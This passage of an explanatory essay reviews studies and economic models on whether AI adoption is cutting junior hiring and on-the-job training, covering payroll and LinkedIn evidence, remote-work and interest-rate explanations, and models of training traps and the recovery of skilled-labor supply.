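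A second study, Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), used LinkedIn résumés and job postings from more than 280,000 American firms to compare those that adopted AI with those that did not. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work. In the May 2026 version, 10,433 firms qualified, with about 16% of the jobs in the data. Before 2023, junior employment followed parallel trends in both groups. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Junior staff at adopters also became less likely to leave, but hiring fell by more than departures did.

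The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms overestimated the technology, the decline may be temporary.

Evidence from elsewhere is broadly similar. ProMarket reports that Swedish employers highly exposed to AI are not laying off many juniors, but are slower to replace those who leave and to hire new ones. Swedish law protects workers by length of service, so freezing recruitment is easier than choosing whom to dismiss. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) finds that hiring is expected to fall significantly more for entry-level staff, but that the fall depends on the tasks they do. For example, trainees who mainly talk to clients are harder to replace than those who fill in forms.

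The measured declines are much smaller than the halving in the model. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 would have started work after ChatGPT's release or shortly before it, so a 19% gap in their employment suggests that entry has fallen by roughly a fifth. That would leave the pool 4.5% smaller five years after the first reduced group qualified, and 8% smaller after ten. The loss could be smaller if some people enter these occupations later in life.

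Junior staff who do get hired may learn less. In May, Gartner (2026) warned that AI was leaving them with fewer chances to build judgment. Its analyst Kaelyn Lowmaster argued that employees can now use AI to meet their goals without developing the expertise that more senior roles require. This fits Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers, but Gartner's evidence is weaker. Its survey of 110 HR leaders found that 40% of their organizations had eliminated outdated roles, which does not measure anyone's judgment. Gartner also expects that from 2028 AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, so in its view demand for trained people will rise as fewer become available.

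### Is AI the cause?

Junior hiring could have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and many office jobs had become remote. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, then adjusting for other differences. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth had fallen behind that in the least exposed fifth.

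| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education shrinks the gap the most, and after all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt recent graduates. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's real effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT was released.

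Interest rates probably explain some of the decline. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau paper, estimates that changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025. But it finds no evidence that these changes explain the rapid drop in hiring at the firms most exposed to AI.

Overhiring is a weaker explanation. The gap in the payroll data remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Exposed young workers had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it.

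Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analyzed 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the US, UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77). In separate analyses, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

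Their explanation is that beginners need supervision, which is harder to provide at a distance, so managers may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later, so the result does not depend only on a rating of which jobs could be done remotely. Lambert and Schindler also cite Danish research that combined surveys of AI use with employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

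The dispute remains open. When the payroll study adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap narrowed only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. But the payroll study counted young employees through June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires through 2025. If firms increase their hiring of experienced staff, that share can fall even though they employ no fewer juniors.

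When employers hire fewer beginners, the labor pool ends up with fewer trained adjusters, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for whether that hiring recovers. Lambert and Schindler consider remote work the more hopeful explanation because managers can learn to supervise and teach beginners from a distance. If AI is responsible, employers might have no reason to start hiring them again.

### Why would employers stop training people they will need?

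A company that expects to need experienced staff in ten years has a reason to train some now, but it also has a reason to let other companies pay for the training. The economist Gary Becker analyzed this problem in the 1960s by distinguishing skills that are useful to only one employer from general skills that people can take anywhere. If an employer pays for general training, a rival can hire the trained person with a slightly better offer. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* asks why Goldman Sachs would spend millions training analysts if JPMorgan could later recruit them.

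Firms train people anyway, partly because beginners do useful work while they learn. According to Silicon Continent, a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so the associate helps pay for the training. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) argues that AI makes the old problem worse by removing this work.

Suppose a trainee adjuster costs an insurer $60,000 a year in pay and supervision, and handles claims that would otherwise cost $55,000 a year to process. Two years of training then cost the insurer a net $10,000, which it can afford to lose if the trainee leaves. If an AI system can process the same claims for $5,000 a year, the trainee saves the insurer only $5,000 a year, and the net cost of two years' training rises to $110,000. A rival that trained nobody can use some of the money it saved to offer the newly qualified adjuster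 a raise.

Each insurer is better off if another one trains people, but if they all wait, there will eventually be nobody to hire. Simon Blanchette, a lecturer at McGill University, sees a similar problem in Canada, where some employers cut staff without planning for what comes next and still hope to recruit people with the right skills.

Becker argued that trainees would pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learned. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes this as the standard view. The arrangement works when the pay cut is small. The trainee adjuster might accept $5,000 a year less than the insurer would otherwise pay, but few people could live on $55,000 less.

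### Economic models of the trap

Several recent economic models show how a shortage of trained people could arise even if every firm acts sensibly, but they do not establish that one is under way.

Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* assumes that a trainee has no money to pay for training and cannot simply promise to pay later. The trainee therefore pays with routine work, which loses its value when AI can do it. As Kim (2026), in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, explains, AI also makes a fully trained person more productive, which gives firms a reason to keep training. The outcome depends on a ratio:

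Output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who can only just outperform AI

If this ratio exceeds Euler's number, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If a novice produces $100,000 of work a year and a trained person produces $300,000, the ratio is 3 and the guarantee holds. If AI then improves until a novice has to produce $150,000 to outperform it, while the trained person's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2 and the guarantee no longer holds. Better AI therefore helps only if it raises trained people's output at least as fast as it raises the output a novice needs to outperform it.

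Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, also assumes that novices have no savings, cannot borrow against future earnings and cannot accept a wage below zero. In the model, each novice works beside an expert and reaches that expert's level. When AI does more of the routine work, the best experts take on fewer novices, and the remaining novices learn from weaker experts. Output rises at first, but growth can slow because good practice spreads less widely. This can happen even if the total number of junior jobs stays the same, so studies that count those jobs could miss the harm.

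*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, by Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), models the trap closest to Brown's. In the model, people learn in proportion to the range of tasks that AI leaves to them, and what they learn is useful throughout their industry. Each firm is too small to affect how much the whole industry learns, so it ignores how its own automation affects the future supply of managers. If people can learn a lot on the job, the economy has two possible long-run outcomes. In one, cheaper AI helps managers create new tasks, which give beginners more to learn from. In the other, firms automate so much entry-level work that learning dwindles, which the researchers call a "human-capital trap." They propose taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidizing the creation of new tasks at the same rate.

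This supports Brown's worry that many firms automating together do more harm than one firm automating alone. It also weakens the idea that AI must cause this harm, because the same fall in the price of AI can either increase learning or destroy it.

A model with a similar name, in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), is about losing customers rather than skills. It assumes identical competing firms whose laid-off workers spend less on the industry's products. Suppose replacing one worker saves a firm $20,000 but costs the industry $30,000 in lost sales, shared equally among ten firms. The firm that automates loses only $3,000 in sales and gains $17,000, but the industry loses $10,000. Every firm therefore has a reason to automate, and if they all do, they all end up worse off. The basic model holds wages fixed, but the researchers find that letting them adjust does not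 remove the problem. This trap does not make skilled people scarcer, but if sales fell far enough, firms would have less reason to rehire anybody.

### Could the supply recover?

A shortage of senior workers may not correct itself, according to *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026). Economists normally expect scarcity to raise pay and so attract newcomers, but newcomers have to spend years in junior jobs before they can earn senior pay, and automation can lower junior pay while raising senior pay.

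In their model, people work for two periods, first as juniors and then as seniors, and AI can do junior work but not senior work. Junior workers have to accept whatever the AI costs. If juniors earn $40,000 and seniors $60,000 before automation, one version of the model gives:

Senior pay = $60,000 × ($40,000 ÷ junior pay)^(2/3)

Suppose young people value a dollar of later pay at two-thirds of a dollar today. The career is then worth $80,000 to them at the start. If AI can do the junior work for $36,000, senior pay rises to about $64,400, but the career's value falls to $78,900, so fewer people enter it. If AI can do it for $20,000, senior pay rises to about $95,200 and the career's value rises to $83,500, so more people enter. Higher senior pay can therefore fix the shortage when AI saves a lot of money, but not when it saves a little.

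The model assumes that people can borrow freely and that wages adjust without friction. Its evidence comes from industrial robots. In American industries where robots mostly took over junior tasks, employment fell more and workers' average age rose more.

Employers can also restart training once they notice a shortage. In the labor-pool model, if no newcomers join for five years, 77,400 people remain. If employers then train 10,000 people a year instead of the usual 5,000, the pool recovers about four years after the first new trainees qualify. If qualifying takes five years, the pool recovers about nine years after training restarts, or later if employers can't find enough teachers. *The Capability Transfer* quotes a warning by the researchers Caosun and Aral that training programs depend on experienced people to teach, and that these people may lose their skills too. An employer might still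 be able to hire from another country, as the survival of display manufacturing in Taiwan suggests.

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model such a freeze and recovery. Firms have a fixed number of tasks, which either seniors or juniors can do, and can always find people willing to start as juniors. In one of the paper's examples, 41% of seniors leave each period, and 39.5% of juniors both stay and learn enough to become seniors:

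Seniors next period = 0.59 × seniors now + 0.395 × juniors now

AI then lets each senior complete 2.42 tasks instead of 1.4, but barely helps juniors. With 100 tasks to do, the numbers change as follows:

| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

At first, seniors can do nearly all the work, so firms almost stop hiring juniors. In the next period there are too few seniors, and firms hire 40 juniors to make up for the shortage. If about 5% of people leave an occupation each year, 41% would leave in roughly ten years, so each period would last about a decade. The shortage would therefore appear long after firms had made their savings.

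The recovery depends heavily on the assumption that juniors can do the missing seniors' tasks, only more slowly. Twenty trainees may process as many claims as ten experienced adjusters, but they may not spot the same frauds. Friebel and colleagues also consider firms whose own senior staff are more productive than outsiders. A freeze does more harm at these firms because outside hires can't fully replace the people the firm failed to train.

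The example also shows how the pool can shrink without causing a shortage. Firms eventually need 29 seniors instead of 41, because AI has made each one more productive. If AI improves faster than the pool shrinks, employers may never want the people missing from it. Brown's conclusion holds only if the supply of skill falls faster than the need for it, and nobody has shown that it will.

Competition for staff can even encourage training. Singh and colleagues model two identical firms that cannot easily outbid each other on pay. Some workers will then choose the firm where they learn more, so firms can gain by leaving them real work even when AI could do it better. But the model also predicts that firms may favor their more skilled workers, who value the extra skill most, over beginners. If workers give little thought to what they will learn, firms train less than they would if nobody could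 leave. Shell already requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, though this kind of requirement helps only the people Shell hires.

Some employers are recruiting more juniors. IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the US, and Rework's *AI Is Breaking the Entry-Level Job* (2026) cites a projection by the National Association of Colleges and Employers that hiring of 2026 graduates would rise by about 5.6%. That projection covers all graduates, so hiring could still fall in the occupations most exposed to AI. But entry-level postings on Indeed were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, though postings may differ from hires. Some firms may train more people because they expect a shortage, but the total number of trainees would rise only if these firms added more than other firms cut.

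### What would show the option closing?

If experienced people were becoming scarce, their pay should rise faster in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, and employers should take longer to fill senior vacancies. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found changes mainly in employment, not in base pay. As they note in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which employers might be offering instead. Rising pay alone would not prove scarcity, since AI may be making experienced people more valuable.

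Employment by age would show whether the missing beginners enter exposed occupations later. People who were 22 to 25 in 2023 will be 26 to 29 in 2027. The employment gap should close as they get older if they entered late or found another way in, and spread to the next age group if they never entered. In the payroll study's main sample, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 4.8 percentage points behind by June 2026, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks these trends on a public dashboard, which should show over the next few years whether the gap in this group widens.

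To find out whether laid-off people can still do their old jobs, employers would have to record how many former employees they invite back, how many accept, and how long those people take to work at their old level. Pay and age data would not show this. Comparing people who return after six months with those who return after two or three years would help distinguish fading skills from refusals to return. Employers could record the same figures for outsiders hired to refill the roles. If former employees returned readily but needed longer and longer to recover their skill, higher salaries would not solve the problem, and employers would also have to budget for retraining.
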